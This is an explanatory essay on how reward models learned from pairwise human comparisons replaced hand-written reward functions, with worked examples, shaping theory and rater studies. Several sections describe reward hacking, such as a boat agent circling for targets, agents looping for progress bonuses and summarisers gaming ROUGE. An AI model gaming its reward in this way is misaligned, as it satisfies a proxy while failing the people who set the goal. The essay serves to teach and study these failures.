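# Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, and why they replaced hand-written reward functions

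## Background: rewards, policies and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements. People, called *raters*, compare two behaviours of a system and pick the one they prefer. The two behaviours and a label for the preferred one form a *preference pair*. A neural network, called the *reward model*, learns to predict the raters' choices, and the score it gives a new behaviour serves as the system's reward in further training. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known after companies used it to turn language models, which at first only continue a text, into assistants such as ChatGPT.

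The older way to specify a reward is with a *hand-written reward function*, a formula or program that assigns a number to a behaviour. The number might be the score in a video game, the distance a robot has walked, or the share of automated tests that a piece of code passes. Reward models have replaced hand-written functions in much of the training of language models.

### Policy, state, action, reward and return

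Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a number that grades what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly graded behaviour more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 °F (about 21 °C). The *state* is the current situation, here the room's temperature. The *action* is what the system does next, here turning the heater on or off. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule for choosing an action in each state. At first the thermostat's policy is nearly random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts, it learns to turn the heater on below 70 °F and off otherwise. In general, a policy gives each possible action a probability, and in any system of interest the policy is a neural network.

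Suppose the designer grants a *reward* of 1 for every minute in which the thermometer reads within a degree of 70, and 0 for every other minute. The rule that produces these numbers is the *reward function*. The *return* adds the rewards up over a whole run, usually with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. A run with rewards 0, 1, 1 has a return of 2 if γ is 1, and of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 if γ is 0.9. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, meaning the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The goal is the return rather than the next reward because good actions are often rewarded only later. For example, switching on the heater in a cold room brings no reward in that minute.

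The calculations above take the reward function as given. Lambert describes the reward in this standard setting as a static part of the environment that the designer of the learning system cannot change. No step of the calculation checks whether the reward matches what anyone intended. If the thermometer hangs right above the heater, a policy that keeps that corner at 70 and leaves the rest of the room cold still earns the full return, so training has succeeded by every measure the algorithm uses.

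A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. The thermometer reading is a proxy for a comfortable room, and a passed test is a proxy for good code. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward without doing what the designer meant to encourage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward.

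### A language model as a policy

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program generates a response by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. This makes the model a policy in the technical sense, and the other terms also apply, with some changes.

| Term | Thermostat | Language model |
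|---|---|---|
| State | the room's temperature | the prompt |
| Action | heater on or off | the whole response |
| Policy | a rule from temperature to switch | the model's probabilities for each possible response |
| Reward | a number every minute | one number, after the last token |
| Return | the discounted sum over the run | that same single number |
| What follows an action | a new temperature | nothing: the next prompt comes from a dataset |

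Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set up training this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models. Their program presents a customer's prompt, receives a response, issues one reward and ends the episode. They call it a "bandit" environment, after the slot machine, where each pull brings one payout and doesn't affect the next. Because each episode has only one step, there is nothing to discount, and the long sum above reduces to one term. If x is the prompt, y is the response and r(x, y) is the score, the goal of training is to find the policy whose responses have the highest average r(x, y).

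Designers can also treat each token as an action, with the prompt and all the tokens so far as the state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both this option and the one-step version. The reward still comes only at the end, and *Back to Basics* (2024) takes that as a reason to treat the whole response as one action. With either option, a single reward gives little information. A program of two hundred tokens might receive a score of 0.7, which doesn't show which lines deserved it, and a pattern emerges only over many responses. The one-step version also fits less well when a model works as a coding agent, which runs a command, reads the result and then acts again. The state then changes between actions, and Lambert notes that designers can model such work as a longer sequence of steps.

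The reward function r can be any procedure that turns a prompt and a response into a number, such as a program that runs tests or a neural network trained on raters' judgments. The algorithm works the same way with either, so designers can swap one for the other or add their outputs together.

### The usual training sequence

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token on large amounts of web text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, which people mostly wrote by hand in the early work. Raters then compare different responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons so that the gap between two responses' scores predicts how likely raters are to prefer one to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers,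 and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The score usually includes a deduction, the KL penalty, for responses that would have been improbable before this stage began. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy.

This was the accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT came out, and recipes have become more complex since. Lambert describes four stages for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. The largest round of reinforcement learning used *verifiable rewards*, which a program computes by checking the result. Reward models for general preferences came in only at the end, alongside more verifiable rewards. A program that checks answers is a hand-written reward function, so the claim that learned rewards "replaced" hand-written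 ones fairly described how developers trained chat assistants in 2022 but needs qualifying now.

### Two functions that pass the same tests

Code shows the difference between the two kinds of reward better than most tasks because automated tests already provide a written reward. For example, a program might be given a list of whole-number exam scores and have to return the average of those that are 50 or higher, or 0 if there are none. Here is a clear solution in Python.

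```python
def average_pass(scores):
    """Return the mean of all scores of 50 or more, or 0 if there are none."""
    passes = [s for s in scores if s >= 50]
    if not passes:
        return 0
    return sum(passes) / len(passes)
```

And here is a convoluted one.

```python
def average_pass(scores):
    t, n, i = 0, 0, 0
    while i != len(scores):
        k = not scores[i] < 50
        t, n, i = t + k * scores[i], n + k, i + 1
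    return t / (n or 1) if t else 0
```

A reasonable set of tests for the job would be these four lines, each of which checks one input against the right answer.

```python
assert average_pass([40, 60, 80]) == 70
assert average_pass([50]) == 50
assert average_pass([10, 20]) == 0
assert average_pass([]) == 0
```

Both functions pass all four tests. More tests of the same sort would not distinguish them, since they return the same answer for every list of whole numbers. They have the same *functional correctness*, meaning that both produce the required outputs. If the reward is the share of tests passed, each function gets 1, so the reward gives reinforcement learning no basis for making one more likely than the other.

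A reviewer would readily choose the clear version, which reads almost like ordinary English. The convoluted one multiplies scores by true-or-false values and uses single-letter names that make its purpose hard to see. Its last line also checks whether the *total* is zero, when the task is to check whether *anybody passed*. The two checks agree only because no passing score can be zero. Suppose the school lowers the pass mark to 0 and wants the function to return "no passes" instead of the number 0 when nobody passes. Two small edits to the clear version are enough, but the same edits to the convoluted version make it return "no passes" for a class in which everyone scored 0 and therefore passed.

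The two functions differ in what programmers call *non-functional quality*, meaning the properties of code other than its outputs. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) lists several that people care about, including security, efficiency, conciseness and low complexity. Writing a second reward function for these properties is harder than it looks. One common measure of complexity, which that paper uses, counts the independent paths through a program. The clear function has a loop, a filter and a check for an empty list, while the convoluted one has a loop, an `or` and a final `if`, so by the usual way of counting each has four paths. Both are also six lines long. A more sophisticated metric would separate them, but a policy trained on that metric could learn to exploit it.

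*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Fowler and Beck, who wrote in 1999 that "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition" for deciding when code needs restructuring. However, the paper also quotes Buse and Weimer's 2010 finding that people agree significantly, though not overwhelmingly, about what readable code looks like, so a reward learned from people's choices also reflects their disagreements.

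The gap illustrated by the toy pair above also appears in real software. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades such changes with automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after adjusting for their strictness, as they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had in fact accepted. They rejected some changes for code quality and others because they broke something else or failed to fix the problem, so the tests had passed some changes that did not work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old,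 so I would not rely on "half" as a figure for today's systems. Whatever the current figure, a test suite gives the same pass to changes that a maintainer would accept and changes that a maintainer would reject.

Tests are still necessary. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 language models on functional correctness and on how well they followed instructions about non-functional properties, and found that the two measures together predict people's preferences substantially better than either does alone. A program can check whether the instructions in that study were followed, so some of what reviewers want can be written as a rule, though much of it is hard to write that way.

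OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the early experiments, described one task, a backflip by a simulated robot, as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The readability of `average_pass` is also easy to judge and hard to specify, whereas four lines of tests specify its arithmetic well enough. Most of what people ask of AI systems involves both kinds of requirement, so for each part of a task the designer has to choose between writing the reward by hand and having a model learn it from people's choices.

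## Hand-written reward functions and how they go wrong

The simplest hand-written reward function is a *sparse* reward, which is positive only on success, for instance 1 when a robot reaches the door and 0 at every other moment. It usually matches the designer's aim because it specifies little else, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the robot almost at random, and if random movement never gets it to the door, every run scores 0, including those that came close.

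Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the difficulty in a small grid world where an agent must find the one gap in a line of lava. With a sparse reward, the agent soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the gap. Of the late runs that hit the time limit, 88% ended with the agent still on the wrong side.

A *shaped* reward also gives points for progress, such as one for every metre the agent moves closer to the door. Sutton and Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook advises against this because a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe that designers seldom follow this advice, and that Sutton and Barto themselves break it by giving one of their agents a bonus for exploring. Shaping gets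 training started, but a policy can learn to collect any of these extra rewards without ever reaching the door.

### A formula for a backflip

When OpenAI announced its 2017 experiments, it also published a shaped reward for making Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do a backflip. At every time step a short program computes

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1j + 0.05s)

from four measurements.

| Symbol | Measurement | Behaviour that raises it |
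|---|---|---|
| b | speed of backward rotation | turning over backwards |
| h | height of the body | rotating in the air and not on the ground |
| j | each motor's push times the speed of its joint, added over three joints | driving the joints hard in the direction they are already moving |
| s | speed of backward travel | sliding or jumping backwards |

Rotation multiplies the whole bracket, so the other three terms only scale it up. If j and s are zero, a robot that rotates backwards at 5 radians per second (about four-fifths of a full turn) earns 5 × 1.3 = 6.5 at a height of 1 and 7.25 at a height of 1.5. A robot that hangs in the air without rotating earns nothing, and one that rotates forwards loses reward.

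Someone asked to describe a backflip would probably mention a take-off, one full turn and a landing on the foot. The formula has no term for the landing, the robot's final posture or smoothness, and it doesn't count turns. Since b is a speed, adding it up over time gives the total angle turned, so two flips earn roughly twice as much as one. A robot that lands cleanly and stands still earns nothing more. In theory, a robot could even collect reward without turning over, by rocking backwards while it is high and forwards while it is low. The height term would make each backward swing add more reward than the forward swing subtracts, though OpenAI reports no such behaviour.

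OpenAI spent two hours writing this function. It made the robot flip, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip it obtained by training on people's comparisons. This is weak evidence about reward functions in general, because it comes from one task and two short animations, judged by the people proposing the new method. The formula is more instructive, since it mostly rewards rotating backwards, preferably high up.

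### Omissions, stand-ins and endless progress

A reward function can leave out something that people care about. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing reward functions automatically, describes a simulated robot that had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The robot scored well on the task's built-in reward function, reaching at least three-quarters of the reference level. But at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The robot did poorly on the benchmark's separate score for patient preferences. The task reward gave comfort too little weight to matter, if any.

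Other reward functions reward a means to the goal instead of the goal itself. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. The score had been a decent proxy for human players, who generally want to win the race and hit the targets on the way, but the agent was trained only to maximize the score.

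Rewarding progress can go wrong if a policy can make the same progress repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for approaching the goal and did not penalize it for retreating, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and moving away without penalty on the other half. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a football-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

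The boat in CoastRunners also went in circles, so DeepMind (2020) treats the game's targets as a badly shaped bonus on top of the race. Klassen's simplified version of the bicycle problem has a large reward at the goal, so fixing the bonus leaves the designer with a sound reward function. In OpenAI's account of the boat race, however, the game does not directly reward progress around the course, so fixing the bonus would not leave a sound reward function.

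### A bonus that loops cannot collect

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to mend the bonus. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a next state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that every policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and vice versa. They also proved that a designer who knows nothing more about the environment has no other form of bonus with the same guarantee.

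A track with three positions (start, middle and goal) illustrates how it works. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 3 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. An ordinary progress bonus might give 1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. The potential-based bonus uses a Φ of 0 at the start and 1 in the middle. Φ must be 0 at the goal, because the guarantee requires a potential of 0 wherever a run ends.

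| Step | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| middle back to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| middle to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

With the ordinary bonus, going straight to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 4.6. Shuttling forever between start and middle returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With the potential-based bonus, shuttling earns nothing, because each trip out and back returns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Going straight to the goal returns 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, the same as with no bonus.

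The same cancellation happens on any route. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second, after discounting, contributes −γΦ(s₁), and so on down the line, until all that remains of the bonuses over T steps is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is 0 if the run ends in a final state, and it shrinks to 0 if the run goes on forever. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so they cannot change which policy is best. The bonuses from a single loop may not add up to exactly zero (a loop that starts in the middle of the track returns −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19), but the total over the whole run is still −Φ(s₀).

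Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested both kinds of bonus on two grid worlds, basing each on the same straight-line distance to the goal. They trained 20 agents with a bonus that rewarded moving closer to the goal but did not penalize moving away, and none learned the task. When these agents took their most probable actions, they moved in loops in nearly every run. The bonuses in a timed-out run totaled between 11.0 and 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 in a timed-out run with the potential-based version.

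As their title implies, the theorem is about which policy is best and does not guarantee that training will find it. In the lava world, learning was no faster with the straight-line potential than with no bonus, because the straight line often leads to the lava instead of the gap. A potential based on the shortest open path did help. With the straight-line potential, 53% of early training runs ended in lava, compared with 23% with the sparse reward. The authors had predicted this from the formula. They defined the potential as minus the distance, so it is negative everywhere except in final states, including lava, where it has to be 0. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava therefore brings a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brings about 0.12. Reaching the goal still earns more reward over a whole run, but a nearly random policy has not yet learned this.

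The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many current systems don't meet this assumption because they revise their guidance as training proceeds.

A potential-based bonus can't fix a wrong base reward, because the theorem guarantees that the bonus preserves whatever policy is best under that reward. If only targets score in CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon is the best of the known strategies before the bonus is added, and it remains so afterwards. Likewise, no choice of Φ can supply the missing concern for the patient's arm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2003 proof by Eric Wiewiora that such a bonus is equivalent to starting the learner with Φ as its first estimate of how good each state is. A good first estimate can speed up learning, but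 it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Word overlap as a reward for text

Before reward models, designers of language systems also used hand-written rewards. For summaries, the usual choice was ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the machine's. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order.

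Suppose ROUGE is used to score summaries against the reference "the council approved the new bridge". The summary "the council rejected the new bridge" contains five of the reference's six words and scores very well, although it means the opposite. "Councillors voted to build another crossing" is accurate but shares no words with the reference. Such cases are uncommon enough across thousands of ordinary summaries that ROUGE is useful for comparing systems. Training a model against it is riskier, because the model learns to do whatever raises the score.

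In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The first learned to imitate the reference summaries word by word, the second learned by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, and the third learned from a weighted mixture of the two objectives.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
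|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on both measures but wrote the least readable summaries of the three. Paulus and colleagues had expected that a system could raise a score like ROUGE without writing more readable or relevant summaries, so they added the imitation objective, which favours word sequences that people write. The mixed model scored more than a point lower on ROUGE-1 than the ROUGE-only model but wrote better summaries.

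This failure is more worrying for language models than the boat example, because the policy didn't have to find an unusual exploit. The reward measured something real about good summaries and the policy got better at it, but readability declined because it barely affected the score.

### How specialists write rewards

Research on how practitioners design reward functions suggests that these cases are not just isolated accidents. Of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the same research as finding that 89% considered their own reward functions suboptimal.

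Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The designer had to supply four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not. 53% of the participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. 83% of the functions were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

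One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. These numbers rank the situations reasonably, but a reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step, while one that sets off for the food risks a string of −1s on the way. The best policy under this reward function is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Most participants (83%) reasoned about how good each situation was in itself, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

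Almost all of them (97%) also shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could learn this task from the sparse version. A reward that worked in one setting often failed in another. In separate computer experiments on the same problem, one reward function scored about seven times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99. A designer who adjusts a reward until training succeeds may therefore have fitted it to one algorithm and its settings without describing the task any better.

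The study was a limited test, since participants spent only an hour on one toy problem and several were undergraduates. But their task was easier than designing a reward for readable code or a considerate robot, because they had only four numbers to choose and the true goal could be measured exactly.

### What speaks for writing rewards by hand

Despite these failures, hand-written reward functions have advantages. They are easy to inspect and correct. Someone reading the backflip formula can quickly see that it contains nothing about landing, and can add a term for it. They also give the same behaviour the same score every time, and they take very little computation to run, even over long training. By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that using human feedback directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive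 for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. When success is easy to define, as in winning a board game or passing a test suite, a sparse hand-written reward may be enough for training.

A language model can also write the reward function. In Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 candidate reward functions as Python programs. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the one whose policy performs best, and gives GPT-4 a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions, and the cycle runs five times. The resulting rewards beat those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. They also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen, which no earlier system had done. The comparison somewhat favors Eureka, which repeated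 the whole search five times and so could try up to 400 reward functions for each task. Even so, it shows that much of the trial and error can be automated.

A lot of later work builds on this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 methods and compares six of them under equal conditions. Only four of the 30 refinements it tested clearly helped, and most of these were simple, such as keeping the best version of a policy seen during training. Extra rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The paper suggests this is probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

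Even with this kind of automation, someone still has to decide what counts as success. Eureka chooses among its candidates using a score for the finished behaviour, which the benchmark's designers wrote by hand. If that score is faulty, a better search exploits the fault more thoroughly. On a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, nine of the 67 policies examined in the 2026 comparison passed 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but the two authors who watched the recordings judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training algorithm was to blame, they wrote policies by hand that hopped along facing backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned comparable reward.

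Some newer methods drop the written score and ask people, or a model that can interpret images, to judge the behaviour. The two raters in the 2026 comparison agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54), and video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm. Still, for many tasks there are few alternatives. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to compute from sensor readings whether the table is clean or the egg properly scrambled. It is not clear how anyone would write that program, but most people could look at two attempts and pick the better one.

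## Why people are asked to compare and not to score

Picking the better of two attempts is only one way for a person to guide training. The alternatives demand more of the person.

| Form of guidance | What the person does | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | performs the task | do it well, often with the system's own body or tools |
| Numerical rating | gives one result a number | turn quality into a number, and use the numbers the same way every time |
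| Approval during training | rewards or punishes the system while it acts | follow the behaviour live and react to the right part of it |
| Written correction | rewrites a response or explains what to change | find the fault and know a remedy |
| Pairwise comparison | picks the better of two results | tell which is better |

Developers can use demonstrations in two ways. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy what the person did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains the person's behaviour, then trains a policy on it. Both need somebody who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is a problem when a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. The best-known system that learns from a person's approval during training is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s. It also learns a reward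 function from the trainer's reactions, but its developers worked on much simpler tasks, which a policy can learn quickly.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts several of these forms on a common footing by treating each as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set has two members. In a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done instead. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same framework, in which the chance of choosing option c is proportional to

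exp(β × r(c))

where r(c) is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 0, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain to win. A flawless demonstration therefore carries a great deal of information, because it beats every alternative at once. A comparison rules out only one alternative, but far more people can supply it.

### Recognising what one could not produce

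The argument for comparisons is that people can often recognise a better result even when they could neither specify nor produce it. The backflip is a good example. The formula that OpenAI spent two hours writing shows how hard a backflip is to specify, and demonstrating one would mean sending the right push to each of the robot's joints at every instant. Yet Christiano and colleagues trained the robot to flip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The judges watched clips of one or two seconds, which showed everything that mattered.

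Long programs are harder to compare. Suppose a rater has to choose between two booking systems of about 600 lines each. One of them checks that a seat is free and only later, in a different function, records the sale. If two customers buy at the same moment, both get the seat. A trial run probably won't reveal the fault, and finding it by reading the code takes much the same skill as writing the program correctly. A rater with ten minutes might well prefer the faulty version because it is shorter and has better comments.

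Research on text gives some support to this worry. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters gave responses overall scores and marked specific types of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies counted for less than they should have. The raters also had trouble judging each criterion separately. When a response had been written for a different prompt, they marked it down for factual accuracy, even though the mismatch didn't make its statements less true.

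Those raters were scoring text and not choosing between programs, but comparing would not have helped them find the errors they missed, though more time or a set of tests might have. The claim about recognition therefore holds best for qualities people can see by reading, such as the readability of a short function, and is doubtful for the correctness of a long one.

### Why ratings are unstable

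Even a rater who sees everything relevant has to turn the judgement into a number, and raters do this differently. Suppose a lenient rater would give the clear version of `average_pass` 6 out of 7 and the convoluted version 4. A stricter rater sees the same gap but scores everything three points lower, so the two versions would get 3 and 1. If the lenient rater happens to score only the convoluted version and the strict rater only the clear one, the worse function ends up with a 4 and the better one with a 3. If they compare the two versions instead, both pick the clear one. Adding a constant c to every score makes no difference to a comparison, because

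(q₁ + c) − (q₂ + c) = q₁ − q₂

Developers could also remove a constant difference by subtracting each rater's average score, provided each has rated enough responses. But real differences aren't always constant. In the evaluation of *TogoMCP*, a system for querying life-science databases, three people scored the same 40 answers. One scored the baseline system's answers 1.40 points higher than a colleague did, but the new system's answers only 0.55 points higher, and the third used a narrower range than either. Such differences in scale don't change the result of a comparison either, as long as each rater's scale keeps the answers in the same order.

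Experts have this problem too. *SmartPlus*, a paper on an eye disease of premature babies, attributes the wide variation in specialists' diagnoses mainly to differences in how abnormal each specialist thinks the blood vessels must look for a diagnosis.

A single rater also uses the scale inconsistently. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, people rated the attractiveness of faces one after another. For every point above average they gave one face, they rated the next face 0.21 points higher than they otherwise would have.

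The psychologist Donald Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, argues that such effects occur because people have no absolute scale to consult. His four listeners heard tones at ten levels of loudness and tried to identify each by number, 3,000 times without feedback. When the same tone came twice in a row, the two answers were correlated at between 0.52 and 0.74, so a listener who had put the tone too high the first time tended to do so again. In Laming's model, each answer starts from the one before:

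answer now = last answer + B × (change in loudness) + error

B varies from one judgement to the next. Because the last answer contains error, errors carry forward and the judgements drift. An expectation about the usual range limits how far they drift. Laming uses the same idea to explain why people cannot reliably tell apart more than about five levels of a single quality, and he applies it to exam marking and medical screening.

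The experiment was small, the listeners differed a lot, and loudness is much simpler than the quality of an essay. Telling the listeners the right answer after each tone also greatly reduced the correlation, but raters of essays or code seldom have a right answer to learn from. If Laming is right, a rater who gives a score is still comparing the item with whatever came before it. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) similarly argues that scoring a text requires the rater to imagine a baseline. Showing two responses together at least gives every rater the same point of reference.

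### When comparing beats scoring

A simple argument against comparisons is that scores should always be at least as informative, because one can work out which of two scores is higher but can't recover the scores from the choice alone.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They set seven tasks for online workers, with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and search results, had no right answer, so for those they counted disagreements between workers.

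| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% |

Workers made fewer errors on every task when they compared items than when they scored them. The simple argument fails because people do not compare by working out two scores and checking which is larger. Workers also finished the comparison tasks sooner, although pairing the items probably left them fewer answers to give. For RLHF, the results are less impressive than the top of the table suggests, because the gap was only two points for taglines and five for search results, the tasks most like judging a response.

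Fewer errors per answer do not settle the matter, because each comparison still says less than a score. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each method could recover the true values of a whole set of items. If n scores are spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is

d × σ² / n

where σ is the typical size of the noise in a score. With 100 scores for 10 items, the error is 0.1 if scores are typically off by 1 point, and 0.9 if they are off by 3. The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to d/n. The numbers of items and answers therefore cancel out when the two methods are set against each other. What remains is how noisy each method is and how widely the items' true values are spread. In plain terms, comparisons carry less information each, so they win when ratings are noisy enough.

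The researchers checked this by estimating the true values from five workers at a time. For distances, where scoring had been much noisier, comparisons cut the squared error from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, scores did very slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons still recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks they checked. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise, but known answers are hard to find when the question is which of two functions is more readable.

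With language models, rating responses and choosing between them can give quite different data. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected people's ratings and choices for the same responses and found that the two disagreed on 58% of pairs, including pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a winner. About 80% of the ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, which leaves little room to separate good responses. The disagreement does not show which method was right. Judged by people's choices, a reward model trained on choices improved on the original system by about twice as much as one trained on ratings, but judged by people's ratings, it did slightly worse than the one trained on ratings.

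### How much better is the winner?

A choice between two responses doesn't record how strongly a person prefers one to the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of one response that corrects dangerous medical advice and another that corrects a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the two improvements look equally important in the data.

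There is a proof that no training method using choices alone can always find the best policy. Suppose policy A is better on a medical prompt and policy B is better on a prompt about style. A developer who cares mostly about medicine wants A, and one who cares mostly about style wants B. But both developers make the same choice on each prompt, so the algorithm gets identical data from them, and whichever policy it returns is wrong for one of them.

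They propose collecting *cardinal* feedback, which records how much better one response is than another, while *ordinal* feedback records only which is better. They asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. Raters reported that this took only 6–10% longer than choosing. In a simplified experiment, training on these amounts produced the policy that the rater preferred overall in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In fuller training, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but training on the amounts did about four percentage points better when the researchers weighted each case by its importance to raters.

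These results support asking raters for more than a choice, but they don't support going back to separate scores, because a rater who names a price is still comparing two responses side by side. The prices may not be stable, since they were hypothetical and Laming's listeners had no absolute scale for the *difference* between two tones either. But the prices did contain some real information, since a model trained on them predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices.

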